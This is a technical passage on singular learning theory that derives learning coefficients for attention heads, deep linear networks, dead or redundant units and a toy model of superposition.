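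*Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks* (Graziani, 2026) calls a weight setting "full" if every weight matrix has the highest rank its shape allows, every hidden unit has non-zero incoming and outgoing weights, and no two units in a layer have proportional incoming weights. The symmetry group acts freely on full settings. A full setting is "good" if only the orbit directions leave the function unchanged to first order. One can test this by computing the rank of the differential of the parameter-function map. For a good setting, this rank equals the number of weights minus the number of hidden units.

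In a follow-up, Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, calculates λ when the data are noisy observations of the polynomial that the network computes. The weights lie in a bounded domain, and some setting in its interior computes the true function. Write W for the weight space, G for the symmetry group, and call the set of all weight settings that compute the true function its fibre. If every real setting in the fibre and the domain is good, and the true function isn't among those computed by settings that aren't full, or a limit of them, then

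λ = (dim W − dim G)/2, m = 1.

If instead the differential has a lower rank r at some full setting of the fibre in the domain's interior, then

λ ≤ (dim W − dim G + r)/4,

which is strictly below the value for good settings. The first result follows because the function is a simple projection near a good setting, in suitable coordinates. The second applies Lin's bound after removing the orbit directions.

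These results distinguish two kinds of singular point in the set of functions a network can compute. At a node, different orbits of weights compute the same function, and separate smooth sheets of the set cross. At a cusp, the differential loses rank at some weight setting. *Learning on a Razor's Edge* illustrates the distinction with cubic curves, and the simplest versions show how it affects λ.

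The curve (t² − 1, t³ − t) passes through the origin at both t = 1 and t = −1. If the loss is the squared distance to the origin, it equals (t² − 1)²(1 + t²), which is about 8(t − 1)² near t = 1 and 8(t + 1)² near t = −1. Each solution has λ = 1/2, and adding their low-loss volumes changes only the constant factor in the total volume, so λ stays at 1/2. The curve (t², t³) has a cusp at the origin. Its loss for the same target is t⁴ + t⁶, which gives λ = 1/4.

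Nodes do not affect λ, because the sheets that cross in the space of functions come from weights in separate places. The global learning coefficient is the smallest of the local ones, and each local coefficient depends only on its own neighbourhood. A cusp, however, affects the loss within one such neighbourhood. According to *Learning on a Razor's Edge* (2025), all singularities of the convolutional networks it studies are nodal, while fully connected networks have cuspidal ones.

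Graziani applies the theorem to a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units, two outputs and squared activations. It has 12 weights and 4 symmetry dimensions. The target function has outputs (x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)². One way to compute it uses x² and y² as the first layer's outputs. Another uses (x + y)² and (x − y)², and relies on the identity

(x² + y²)² = (x² − y²)² + (2xy)².

The fibre has exactly three orbits, one of which needs complex weights, and every setting in the fibre is good. The function is a singular point of the set of functions, but λ = 4 and m = 1 there, the same as at a typical function.

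The theorem is hard to apply widely because it requires checking the whole fibre, and for most networks nobody knows every setting that computes a given function. Graziani identifies some architectures in which every full setting is good, including all those whose activation power is high enough. But for two hidden layers of ten units each, the guarantee holds only for powers above 72,900.

### The full-rank query-key product

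For an attention head whose matrices A and B both have rank k, the theorem applies with D = 2dk and g = k². Varadarajan and colleagues prove that the head reaches the ceiling:

λ = (2dk − k²)/2, m = 1.

The model is a graph transformer, which applies attention to the nodes of a graph. Only its query and key matrices, A and B, are trainable, and a teacher model of the same form supplies the labels. The proof first shows that the loss lies between two constant multiples of ‖ABᵀ − C‖², where C is the teacher's product and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. Only the k² orbit directions leave the product unchanged to first order, so the reduced loss has curvature in every direction.

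With d = 768 and k = 64, λ is 47,104, which is 2,048 (about 4%) lower than the 49,152 for a regular model with the same number of weights. For a million examples, this lowers the complexity penalty by about 28,000.

The result assumes that every change to the product alters the attention probabilities on some inputs. Varadarajan and colleagues stress that this must be checked for the encoder and the data. The assumption can fail, for example, because of layer normalisation, which makes the components of each token vector sum to zero before it applies its adjustable gain and bias. If A and B act on such zero-sum vectors, the part of each matrix along the all-ones direction has no effect. The formula then applies with d − 1 in place of d, and λ falls by another 64 to 47,040, provided that nothing else is redundant. Subtracting k² also gives the wrong answer if the product has rank below k,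 because the stabiliser is then no longer discrete.

### Long orbits and the prior

The infinite length of a rescaling orbit doesn't affect the local coefficient, which depends only on a small neighbourhood. Limiting the weights to a large box doesn't change the exponent in the two-weight example either. If both weights are positive and at most B, the low-loss area around ab = 1 is about 4 log(B) √ε, so raising B from 10 to 1,000 triples the area but leaves λ at 1/2. With independent standard normal priors on the two weights and no box, the prior probability of the whole low-loss region is about 0.27√ε.

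A prior that is smooth and positive at the solution can't change the local exponent, because near that point it only multiplies volumes by factors between two positive constants. Lin makes this point, as do Lau and colleagues. A prior that vanishes at the solution can raise the exponent. For the loss x², a prior density proportional to |x| gives the region |x| < √ε a probability proportional to ε, so λ rises from 1/2 to 1.

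Hard limits on the weights need more care because, as Graziani notes, the unbounded rescaling orbits always meet the edge of a bounded domain. Cutting off part of a neighbourhood can't increase its low-loss volume, so the edge can't lower λ if all the solutions there are good. At a degenerate solution, the shape of the edge can change λ. In Lin's example, the loss xy² near the origin has λ = 2/3 on the domain 0 ≤ x ≤ y and λ = 1/2 on the domain 0 ≤ y ≤ x.

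### ReLU networks

The central step of the proof holds for ReLU networks despite their kinks. Multiplying some weights by t and dividing others by t is a smooth operation for any activation function. The volume comparison requires only this smooth action and the invariance of the loss, not derivatives of the loss, so V(ε) and v(ε) stay within constant factors of each other.

Without analyticity, however, v(ε) is not guaranteed in general to follow a law of the form ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1). If it does, the full loss has the same λ and m. Lau and colleagues say that the technical assumptions of singular learning theory are sufficient but not necessary for many of its results, and that most of these assumptions can be relaxed case by case. Averaging over inputs also removes many kinks. For example, max(0, x − t) has a kink at t = x, but for t between 0 and 1, its average over x from 0 to 1 is (1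 − t)²/2, which is smooth.

The ceiling of (D − g)/2 requires some regularity in the loss. For a single weight x with loss |x|, the region where the loss is below ε has length 2ε, so λ = 1, twice the usual maximum. This can't happen for squared error at an exact fit with bounded inputs, because small changes to the weights change the outputs at most proportionally, and the loss therefore rises at most quadratically. If the reduced loss also rises at least quadratically in every direction, λ reaches (D − g)/2. Neither condition requires the loss to have second derivatives.

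### Symmetries that overlap

When a network has several symmetries, g is the dimension of the orbit they generate together. Adding up their separate dimensions can count the same direction twice. Take f(x) = abcx, with three weights whose product should be 1. One can rescale a against b, b against c, or a against c, with velocities

(a, −b, 0), (0, b, −c), (a, 0, −c).

The third is the sum of the other two, so the orbit has two dimensions and λ = (3 − 2)/2 = 1/2. Subtracting three would give λ = 0, which would be right only if the loss were zero throughout a neighbourhood. For linear convolutional networks with L layers, Graziani finds that the symmetry group consists of one scaling factor per layer, with the factors multiplying to 1, so its dimension is L − 1. To find the orbit's dimension in general, one can put the velocity vectors of all the known symmetries into a matrix and compute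 its rank at the solution.

The rescalings of hidden units in different layers are independent, even though units in neighbouring layers share weights. If a combination of rescalings leaves every weight unchanged, it can't have rescaled any first-layer unit, because that would change the unit's non-zero incoming weights. The same reasoning then applies to the second layer, and so on. Graziani uses this argument to prove that the group acts freely. It also holds for ReLU networks, so g is the number of hidden units if each has some non-zero incoming weight.

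In a transformer, the query-key and value-output changes of basis act on different matrices, so their dimensions add. Rescaling a single column of the query matrix against the same column of the key matrix is already part of the k²-dimensional change of basis, so it adds no dimensions. If the architecture allows rotations of the residual stream and the token embeddings span the space, the rotations' d(d − 1)/2 dimensions are also added, because the rotations change the embeddings, which the changes of basis inside the heads leave fixed.

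## What changes when weights are rank-deficient or units are dead

The formula λ = (D − g)/2 holds only if the solution has a discrete stabiliser and the loss curves upwards in every direction transverse to the orbit. Both conditions fail when an attention head has more columns than it needs, or when a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. The orbit then has a lower dimension, which alone would raise the upper bound on λ. But λ usually falls, because the loss is much flatter in other directions.

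### Why the orbit shrinks

Suppose the best query-key product C = ABᵀ has rank r, where A and B are d × k matrices and k > r. With suitable axes, C is a diagonal matrix with r positive entries σ₁, …, σᵣ and zeros everywhere else. The balanced factorisation puts √σᵢ in both A and B and sets the last k − r columns of each matrix to zero, so the 2d(k − r) weights in those columns contribute nothing to the product.

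A change of basis ξ belongs to the stabiliser if Aξ = A and Bξ^(−T) = B. The first equation forces the top r rows of ξ to be an identity matrix followed by zeros. The second then forces the lower-left block to be zero, which leaves

ξ = [[I, 0], [0, G]],

where G can be any invertible matrix with k − r rows and columns. The stabiliser is therefore GL(k − r), the group of all such matrices, because mixing columns of zeros gives columns of zeros. It has (k − r)² dimensions, so the orbit has

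k² − (k − r)² = r(2k − r).

For a head with d = 8, k = 4 and r = 2, the orbit has 12 dimensions, compared with 16 at full rank.

### The loss near the balanced factorisation

We divide C into four blocks by separating the first r rows and columns from the rest. Small changes to the weights alter C₁₁, C₁₂ and C₂₁ to first order, because they multiply the non-zero entries √σᵢ. They alter C₂₂ only to second order, because both factors in each of its terms start at zero.

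Part of C₂₂ follows from the other three blocks. Subtracting it gives

R = C₂₂ − C₂₁C₁₁⁻¹C₁₂,

known as the Schur complement. Near the solution, the rank of C is r plus the rank of R, so R measures any rank beyond what the target needs. Varadarajan and colleagues use the change of basis to clear the top r rows of the unused columns. R is then a product VS, where V is the remaining part of A's unused columns and S is the transpose of the same part of B. In these coordinates, the loss lies between two constant multiples of

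‖u‖² + ‖VS‖²,

which therefore has the same λ and m as the loss. The weights fall into three blocks:

| Coordinates | Number | For d = 8, k = 4, r = 2 | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| u: changes to C₁₁, C₁₂ and C₂₁ | r(2d − r) | 28 | Quadratic |
| V and S: the unused columns | 2(d − r)(k − r) | 24 | Only through the product VS |
| t: position along the orbit | r(2k − r) | 12 | None |

The Hessian has rank 28 and 36 zero modes. The orbit accounts for only 12 of these zero modes, and the other 24 are the entries of V and S. Changing either matrix alone has no effect while the other is zero, but changing both raises the loss quartically. The stabiliser GL(k − r) acts on this block by taking V to VG and S to G⁻¹S, which leaves the point V = S = 0 fixed but moves the points around it.

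### The exact coefficient

The u block adds r(2d − r)/2 to λ, and the t block adds nothing. The remaining term, ‖VS‖², comes from reduced-rank regression, which is linear regression with a coefficient matrix written as a product of two thinner matrices. Aoyagi (2005), in *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation*, a joint paper with Watanabe, determined λ and m for this model. Varadarajan and colleagues apply the result to V and S and obtain

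λ = r(2d − r)/2 + [(d − r)(k − r) − ⌊(k − r)²/4⌋]/2,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The multiplicity m is 2 if k − r is odd and 1 if it is even.

The rounded term comes from a dimension count. Let a = d − r and s = k − r, and suppose V has rank i. The matrices V of rank i form a set of dimension i(a + s − i). For VS to be zero, each of the a columns of S must lie in the (s − i)-dimensional space that V sends to zero, so S has a(s − i) dimensions. Together, the pairs have sa + i(s − i) dimensions out of 2sa, so they satisfy sa − i(s − i) independent conditions. This number is smallest when i is as close as possible to s/2, where i(s − i) equals ⌊s²/4⌋. V and S contribute half of this minimum to λ. If s is odd, two values of i tie, and m is 2.

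The next table compares the exact value with simpler estimates, for the small head and for a head of realistic size.

| Method | d = 8, k = 4, r = 2 | d = 768, k = 64, r = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the rank of the Hessian | 14 | 24,064 |
| Exact λ | 19.5 | 35,712 |
| Upper bound for missing curvature | 20 | 35,840 |
| Half the weights left after subtracting k² | 24 | 47,104 |
| Half the weights left after subtracting r(2k − r) | 26 | 47,616 |

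Using the correct orbit dimension makes the estimate worse, because the resulting estimate treats every entry of V and S as an ordinary quadratic parameter. The upper bound in the third row is the earlier one, which counts 1/4 for each direction without curvature. It is close, but omits the rounded term.

In the larger head, halving the rank of the target lowers λ by 11,392, more than five times the reduction due to the full-rank symmetry. With a million examples, this reduces the complexity penalty by about 157,000. Even lowering the target's rank from 64 to 63 reduces λ by (d − k)/2, or 352.

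### Limits of the result

Like the full-rank result, the theorem covers only the query and key matrices of a graph transformer, and it assumes that every change to their product affects the attention probabilities. Varadarajan and colleagues have not yet compared the formula with sampling estimates.

They prove it at the balanced factorisation, and hence at every point on the same orbit. Other factorisations of the same product can have a different λ. In the small head, suppose the unused columns of B are zero but all four columns of A are linearly independent. Then V has full rank and ‖VS‖² behaves like ‖S‖². The 12 entries of S therefore act as ordinary parameters, so λ = (28 + 12)/2 = 20, compared with 19.5 at the balanced factorisation. The stabiliser is trivial and the orbit has all 16 dimensions, yet λ is below the 24 that the free symmetry alone would allow. The LLC depends on which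 solution training reaches, even among solutions that compute the same function.

The formula also assumes that the rank is exactly r. If the remaining singular values of C are tiny but not zero, λ takes its full-rank value in the limit of zero tolerance. But at tolerances well above the squares of those singular values, the low-loss volume scales as if the rank were r. An effective parameter count for a trained head therefore depends on the tolerance, which should be reported with it.

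### Single weights and powers

The two-weight network f(x) = abx with a target of zero is the case d = k = 1 and r = 0. The drop in rank raises m from 1 to 2 but leaves λ at 1/2. By the formula, a drop in rank leaves λ unchanged only if d = k and the rank is one below its maximum. Attention heads usually have d much larger than k, so any drop in rank lowers λ.

When a polynomial unit b(ax)ᵖ, with p at least 2, replaces abx, the loss for a target of zero is proportional to a²ᵖb². Graziani notes that λ then falls to 1/(2p), with m = 1. With squared activations (p = 2), λ is 1/4. For any other target the unit can fit, λ is 1/2.

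λ falls in this way because the activation function is flat at zero, not because the orbit shrinks. At (a, b) = (0, 1), the rescaling orbit still has one dimension, but λ is 1/(2p) there as well, because the loss grows like a²ᵖ.

Depth can make this flatness more extreme. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues computed λ exactly for polynomial networks that use the same 2-by-2 weight matrix in every layer. The matrix's entries all depend on two parameters. They set the target to zero and computed λ where both parameters are zero. With squared activations, λ was 3/4 for one layer, 1/4 for two and 3/124 for five. They suggest that repeating the weights makes the loss vanish to a higher order at that point.

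### Deep linear networks

For linear networks, an exact formula exists at any depth. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, states it together with the multiplicity. Let the layers, including input and output, have widths d₀, …, d_L, and let the true product of the L weight matrices have rank r. Each layer has an excess width Mᵢ = dᵢ − r. If some layer has no excess width, then

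λ = [r(d₀ + d_L) − r²]/2, m = 1.

Otherwise, select the ℓ + 1 layers with the smallest excess widths, where ℓ is chosen so that their sum T is at least ℓMᵢ for every selected layer and less than ℓMᵢ for every other layer. Let a be the remainder when T is divided by ℓ, or ℓ itself if there is no remainder. Then

λ = [r(d₀ + d_L) − r²]/2 + [T² + a(ℓ − a)]/(4ℓ) − ¼ΣMᵢ²,

m = a(ℓ − a) + 1,

where the sum runs over the selected layers. A hidden layer too wide to be selected has no effect on λ, however many weights it adds. Biases add little too. With K outputs, biases in every layer raise λ by only K/2, because the output bias can absorb the effect of all the others.

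This formula gives the smallest λ among all solutions. It gives 19.5 and 35,712 for the two attention heads above, so no other factorisation has a lower λ than the balanced one.

If every layer has width 100, the formula gives the following values:

| Weight matrices | Weights | λ for a target of rank 100 | λ for a target of rank 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 4,550 |
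| 3 | 30,000 | 5,000 | 4,400 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,190 |
| 60 | 600,000 | 5,000 | 4,115 |

For the full-rank target, each additional matrix adds 10,000 weights and 10,000 symmetry directions, and λ does not change. For the target of rank 40, λ falls with depth until the number of matrices reaches the excess width, 60, and then stays at 4,115. Aoyagi regards this decrease as one theoretical reason why deep linear networks are effective. In this example, λ decreases only because the target has a lower rank than the network allows.

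Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, started from Aoyagi's complicated formula for the learning coefficient and found that the coefficient is simply half the codimension of the solution set. The codimension is the total number of weights minus the dimension of the set's largest piece.

Their argument uses a larger symmetry group. If the target is zero, changing the basis of the input and output spaces, as well as the hidden ones, keeps the product zero. The solutions then form finitely many orbits, each identified by the ranks of all products of consecutive matrices. λ equals (D − d)/2, where d is the dimension of the largest orbit. An orbit's dimension therefore does determine λ, but it is an orbit of the larger group, not the network's own symmetry group, and it need not contain the solution in question.

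Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi also prove that, for a target of zero, the codimension doesn't depend on the order of the widths. A network with widths 6, 2 and 6 has 24 weights, and one with widths 2, 6 and 6 has 48, but both have λ = 5.5.

In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) give a version for individual solutions when all widths are equal: the LLC is half the smallest codimension among the pieces of the solution set that pass through the solution. Finding these pieces requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, so for arbitrary solutions they used networks of up to about 10,000 weights.

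For analytic losses in general, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ. For example, the solutions of the polynomial unit with a target of zero are the two axes, which have codimension 1, but λ is 1/(2p) instead of 1/2. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi therefore call deep linear networks "mildly singular", and Hitchcock and Hoogland warn against extrapolating from these networks to other models.

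### Dead hidden units

A hidden unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero is the counterpart of an unused column in an attention head. Rescaling such a ReLU unit leaves its weights at zero, so each such unit reduces the dimension of the network's orbit under rescaling by one.

Consider a single ReLU unit with N inputs, M outputs and no bias, and suppose the target is zero. Write b for its incoming weights and a for its outgoing weights. If the unit is active on some inputs whatever the direction of b, the squared error lies between constant multiples of ‖a‖²‖b‖². The volume factors for the lengths of a and b are ‖a‖^(M−1) and ‖b‖^(N−1), so the formula for products of powers gives

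λ = min(M, N)/2

when all the weights are zero, with m = 2 if M = N. For M = N = d, this is the result for an attention head with one unused column and nothing else.

A working unit contributes (M + N − 1)/2 if rescaling is its only degeneracy. With 768 inputs and 768 outputs, that is 767.5, compared with 384 for the dead unit. Subtracting the orbit dimension from the parameter count before halving would wrongly suggest that the contribution rises slightly to 768 when the unit dies, because a dead unit has no orbit.

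If the outgoing weights a are zero but the incoming weights b aren't, the unit still has a one-dimensional rescaling orbit, but none of its N incoming weights affects the output. The loss then behaves like ‖a‖², and λ is M/2. Hitchcock and Hoogland list this case among the "elimination singularities" and note that skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, can help avoid them.

The term "dead ReLU" usually refers to a unit that is never active on the data, whatever its weights. Aoyagi gives an example with two positive inputs, incoming weights of −1 and a bias of −1. Such a unit adds nothing to λ, because small changes to any of its weights leave the loss unchanged. Whether this unit is dead depends on the range of the inputs, whereas a unit with zero weights is inactive on any data.

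Aoyagi removes the units that are never active, then writes λ for a ReLU network with one hidden layer as a sum of linear-network coefficients, one for each group of hidden units. For a single working unit with a bias, the formula gives (M + N)/2. The unit has M + N + 1 weights, and this value is half of what remains after subtracting one for rescaling.

### Bounds for smooth activation functions

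Networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh have no continuous rescaling symmetry, but unused units lower λ in them too. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) studies networks without biases that have N inputs, H hidden units, M outputs and an analytic activation function that equals zero at zero. The true function needs only H* hidden units, and the other h = H − H* have zero incoming and outgoing weights.

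The activation function affects λ through its Taylor expansion at zero. An unused unit with outgoing weight a and incoming weights b contributes a term proportional to a(b·x)^q for each order q at which the activation function has a non-zero derivative at zero. For tanh, these orders are 1, 3, 5 and so on. Higher-order terms are less sensitive to small weights, so they add less to λ.

Kurumadani turns the resulting bound into a shopping problem. The budget is Nh, the number of incoming weights of the unused units, and the demand is Mh, the number of their outgoing weights. An item from order q costs q, and the stock at that price is M times the number of monomials of degree q in the inputs. One buys the cheapest items first, with fractions allowed, until the budget or the demand runs out. Then

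2λ ≤ (M + N)H* + number of items bought.

In a network with one input and one output, ten unused tanh units have 20 weights but add at most 22/7, or about 3.1, to the effective parameter count. This bound comes from counting how many of the odd numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on fit into a total of 10. The first three add up to 9, and the remaining 1 is a seventh of the next number, so the count is 3 + 1/7 = 22/7.

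The rule also reproduces earlier results. For b(ax)ᵖ, a budget of 1 covers 1/p of an item, which gives λ = 1/(2p). In a tanh network with no more unused units than inputs, each unused unit adds at most min(M, N)/2 to λ, the same as the ReLU unit with zero weights.

The bound requires the relevant functions of the inputs to be linearly independent. For polynomial activations other than the identity, Kurumadani treats only a target of zero. With a single input, the bounds for tanh match exact values that Aoyagi found in 2009. With more inputs, they can be too high. For a linear network with n inputs, n hidden units, n outputs and a target of zero, the bound is n²/2, while the exact value is 3n²/8 for even n. The bound corresponds to solutions in which one weight matrix is zero and the other is unrestricted, and the exact value to solutions in which both matrices have rank n/2.

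Nor are zero weights always the most degenerate way for a unit to be redundant. Suppose a network with one input and one output has one working tanh unit with weights a₁ and b₁, both non-zero, and one redundant unit. If the redundant unit has zero weights, it adds 1/2 to λ. Suppose instead that its outgoing weight a₂ is zero and its incoming weight is b₁ + δ, with δ = 0 at the solution. For small a₂ and δ, it contributes

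a₂ tanh(b₁x) + a₂δ x tanh′(b₁x) + ½a₂δ² x² tanh″(b₁x) + ⋯

Small changes to a₁ and b₁ can cancel the first two terms. The remaining loss behaves like (a₂δ²)², which adds only 1/4 to λ. With up to nine redundant tanh units, copying a working unit in this way is at least as degenerate, by Kurumadani's bounds, as setting the redundant units' weights to zero. With ten or more, zero weights give the smaller bound.

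## Degeneracy that comes from the data and the learned function

An architecture-wide symmetry holds at every weight setting and on every input, but other flat directions exist only for certain data or at certain solutions. For example, a spare tanh unit lowers the learning coefficient λ only when the target function needs fewer units than the network has. This kind of degeneracy can make one solution much flatter than another, even when their symmetry orbits have the same dimension.

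In linear regression, the data alone can create a flat direction. The model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has no weight symmetries, because different weights always give different functions. But if x₂ = 2x₁ in every example, the loss depends only on w₁ + 2w₂, and λ is 1/2 instead of 1. Moving along the flat direction changes the model's output for an input such as (1, 0), but no such input occurs in the data.

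A direction can also be flat for every input, but only at particular solutions. For example, if two ReLU units have identical incoming weights, moving outgoing weight from one unit to the other leaves the function unchanged everywhere, but the same move changes the function if their incoming weights differ in direction.

### Three sources inside a layer

Bushnaq and colleagues derive three sources of data-dependent degeneracy from the signals inside a trained network. They use a "behavioural loss", the mean squared difference between the outputs of the altered network and those of the original on the training inputs. The original weights always minimise this loss, even if training stopped early. Changes that replace one set of errors with another of the same average size leave the training loss flat, but they raise the behavioural loss and so are excluded.

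Take a layer with weight matrix W. Let a(x) be the activations that enter it, and let J(x) hold the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the layer's results Wa(x). Backpropagation computes these derivatives during training. A small change V to the weight matrix changes the outputs, to first order, by

J(x) V a(x).

The Hessian of the behavioural loss measures the average square of this change, so V is a zero mode if and only if J(x)Va(x) = 0 for every training input x.

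The first source is linear dependence among the activations. Suppose some fixed vector c satisfies c · a(x) = 0 on all the training data. Then V = ucᵀ has no effect for any vector u, because

(W + ucᵀ)a(x) = Wa(x) + u(c · a(x)) = Wa(x).

The vector u has one entry for each unit in the next layer, so each dependence gives that many free directions. The equation is exact for changes of any size, so the loss stays constant along these straight lines. Bushnaq and colleagues treat a bias as the weight on an extra activation that always equals 1, so a unit with a constant output on the data also creates a dependence.

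The second source is linear dependence among the backpropagated gradients. If J(x)r = 0 for some fixed vector r and all training inputs, then V = rvᵀ is a zero mode for any v, which gives one zero mode for each unit in the previous layer. These directions need not be free, because changing W changes the layer's outputs, which can change J(x). In the one-weight model y = (wx)², for example, the derivative of y with respect to wx is 2wx, which vanishes at w = 0, so w is a zero mode there. But the behavioural loss is proportional to w⁴, so λ is 1/4, whereas a free direction would add nothing to λ.

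These two sources overlap when both are present. Let the layer have d inputs and e outputs. If the activations span α dimensions and the gradients span β dimensions, the two sources together give de − αβ zero modes. With d = 4, e = 5, α = 3 and β = 4, there are 20 − 12 = 8 zero modes. Adding the separate counts of 5 and 4 would give 9, because one direction would be counted twice.

The third source is a group of ReLU units that fire on exactly the same training inputs, which Bushnaq and colleagues call synchronised. Write W_S for the group's incoming weights and U_S for its outgoing weights. On the training data, the group contributes

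r(x) U_S W_S a(x),

where r(x) is 1 when the units fire and 0 when they don't. The group thus acts like a small linear network with an on-off switch. Replacing W_S by CW_S and U_S by U_S C⁻¹ leaves its contribution unchanged, provided that the units still fire on the same inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues guarantee this by using only matrices C with non-negative entries, since mixing positive numbers in this way gives positive numbers, and mixing negative numbers gives negative ones. On a finite dataset where no unit's input is exactly zero, any C close enough to the identity also works.

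A group of s synchronised units has s² such directions if their incoming weights are linearly independent on the data. The s diagonal entries of C correspond to the usual ReLU rescalings, so synchronisation adds the other s² − s.

If two attention heads attend to the same tokens with the same weights on all the training data, their value and output matrices can mix as if they belonged to one head of twice the width. With head width k, the combined change of basis has 4k² dimensions, compared with 2k² for the two heads separately. For k = 64, this adds 8,192 flat directions and lowers the learning coefficient λ by 4,096 if the other directions are regular.

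### Counting directions in a small layer

Suppose four activations feed three ReLU units, which feed three outputs, with no biases. The first matrix has 12 weights and the second has 9, for a total of 21. Each ReLU unit contributes one rescaling direction, so the symmetry-reduced count is 18.

If one linear dependence holds among the four activations on the training data, it frees one direction in each unit's incoming weights, three in all. If two of the three units also always fire together, they add 2² − 2 = 2 more free directions. This leaves 13 parameters that affect the outputs. If the loss curves upwards in all of them, λ is 13/2, compared with a symmetry ceiling of 9.

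Counting the degrees of freedom in what the network can compute on the data gives the same answer. The activations span three dimensions, so the two synchronised units contribute a 3-by-3 matrix of rank 2, which has 2(3 + 3 − 2) = 8 degrees of freedom. The remaining unit contributes a matrix of rank 1, which has 5. This count matches the earlier one only if the data are varied enough to distinguish the two contributions.

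Exact dependence and exact synchronisation are rare in practice. If the activations have root-mean-square size σ along some direction, changing the matching weights by δ raises the loss by about δ²σ². If we tolerate a loss increase of ε, these weights can move by about √ε/σ. With ε = 0.0001 and σ = 0.001, they can move by 10, so they are free for most purposes even though they would still contribute to the limiting λ. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore define an effective parameter count that treats directions in which the activations are smaller than √ε as unused.

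Weights that are free on the training data may still matter on new data. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, reduces this risk. It pushes weights along unused activation directions towards zero, so the network ignores any new variation in those directions at test time. They present the three sources as a starting point and do not expect them to account for all the degeneracy in real networks.

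### Symmetries at particular solutions

A tanh network with one hidden layer has only discrete architecture-wide symmetries. Continuous families of weights that give the same function on all inputs appear only at special solutions. For example, a unit with zero outgoing weights can have any incoming weights. A unit with zero incoming weights has constant output, so the output bias can offset any change in its outgoing weights. Two tanh units can also exchange outgoing weight, as identical ReLU units can, if their incoming weights and biases are equal or exactly opposite.

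ReLU networks have further possibilities because of the identity

ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z).

Reversing the direction of a ReLU unit thus changes the function only by a linear term. If the linear terms of several units cancel, one can reverse all of them and correct the output bias. For example,

ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(−x) = ReLU(2 − x) + ReLU(x) − 2

for every x. This gives a separate copy of the solution, so it doesn't create a flat direction.

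Two opposed units can create a flat direction, though. The function

ReLU(x − t) − ReLU(t − x) + t

equals x for every t, so the point where the two units switch over can slide along the line without any effect. The network has seven parameters, namely an incoming weight, a bias and an outgoing weight for each unit, plus the output bias. Two rescalings give a symmetry ceiling of 5/2. The sliding direction lowers λ to 2, assuming that the inputs are spread over an interval around t.

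The functional dimension of a network at a given weight setting is the number of independent ways small weight changes can alter its function. In this example it is 4, compared with 5 at typical settings of the same network. Architecture-wide symmetries set an upper limit on the functional dimension at every weight setting, but at some settings it is lower than that limit.

In deeper networks, the functional dimension can even take different values over whole regions of weight space. Consider two ReLU units in a row,

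f(x) = v · ReLU(u · ReLU(wx + b) − β),

with u, v and w positive. The two rescalings reduce the five parameters to three. If β is negative, the second unit is always on, and the function has an adjustable slope, kink and offset. Its functional dimension is 3. If β is positive, the second unit is off wherever the first unit has its kink, and the function simplifies to

f(x) = v · ReLU(uwx + ub − β).

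Only the slope and the kink remain adjustable. Changing b and β together so that ub − β stays fixed doesn't change the output for any input, so λ is 1 instead of 3/2. This hidden symmetry holds throughout the region where β is positive but disappears when β is negative, so it isn't a symmetry of the whole architecture.

### Pentagons and hexagons in a model of superposition

Superposition is the representation of more features than a network has dimensions to hold them. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, study a small network in which the learning coefficients of several solutions can be calculated exactly. The network tries to reproduce its input:

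f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The input x has six features, and the 2-by-6 matrix W compresses them into two hidden dimensions. Each input has one active feature, chosen at random, with a strength drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The loss is the mean squared error of the reconstruction.

W has 12 entries and b has 6, which makes 18 parameters. Rotating the two-dimensional hidden space replaces W by OW, where O is a rotation matrix, and leaves WᵀW unchanged. This is the only continuous architecture-wide symmetry, and it limits λ to at most (18 − 1)/2 = 8.5.

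Each column of W represents one feature as an arrow in the plane. Chen and colleagues prove that certain regular polygons are critical points of the loss. In the hexagon, six arrows of equal length point in evenly spaced directions. The pentagon has five equal, evenly spaced arrows, and the sixth has length zero.

| Solution | Sixth bias | Free parameters besides the rotation | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
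| Pentagon | Negative | 3 | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon | 1/12 | 0 | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | Same as the others | 0 | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The hexagon reaches the ceiling because the loss curves upwards in every direction except the rotation. The pentagon with a negative sixth bias doesn't represent the sixth feature. Its sixth output is zero on all the data and stays zero after small changes to the sixth column or the sixth bias. The other biases are also negative, so a small sixth column doesn't switch on any other output when only the sixth feature is active. Small changes to the column's two entries and the sixth bias therefore leave the loss unchanged, and λ is (18 − 1 − 3)/2 = 7.

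Raising the sixth bias to 1/12 removes all three free directions. The sixth output is then always on, with a constant value equal to the feature's average, because the feature is active in one input out of six and has an average strength of 1/2 when active. Small changes to the sixth column of W or to the sixth bias now alter the output and raise the loss. The two versions of the pentagon have the same W, but their learning coefficients differ by 1.5.

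The pentagon's free directions also depend on the data. If two features could be active at once, a small sixth column would change the outputs of the other features whenever the sixth was active, so only the negative bias would remain free.

A Bayesian learner weighs the pentagon's lower λ against the hexagon's lower loss. Chen and colleagues use a noise model in which minus the log-probability of an example is half its squared error, plus a constant. With n examples, the leading terms of the free energy are then

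½n × loss + λ log n.

By these terms alone, the pentagon with λ = 7 beats the hexagon up to about 1,000 examples, and the hexagon wins after that. The true crossing point also depends on lower-order terms, including the volume of each region under the prior. The rotation lowers λ by 1/2 for both solutions, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

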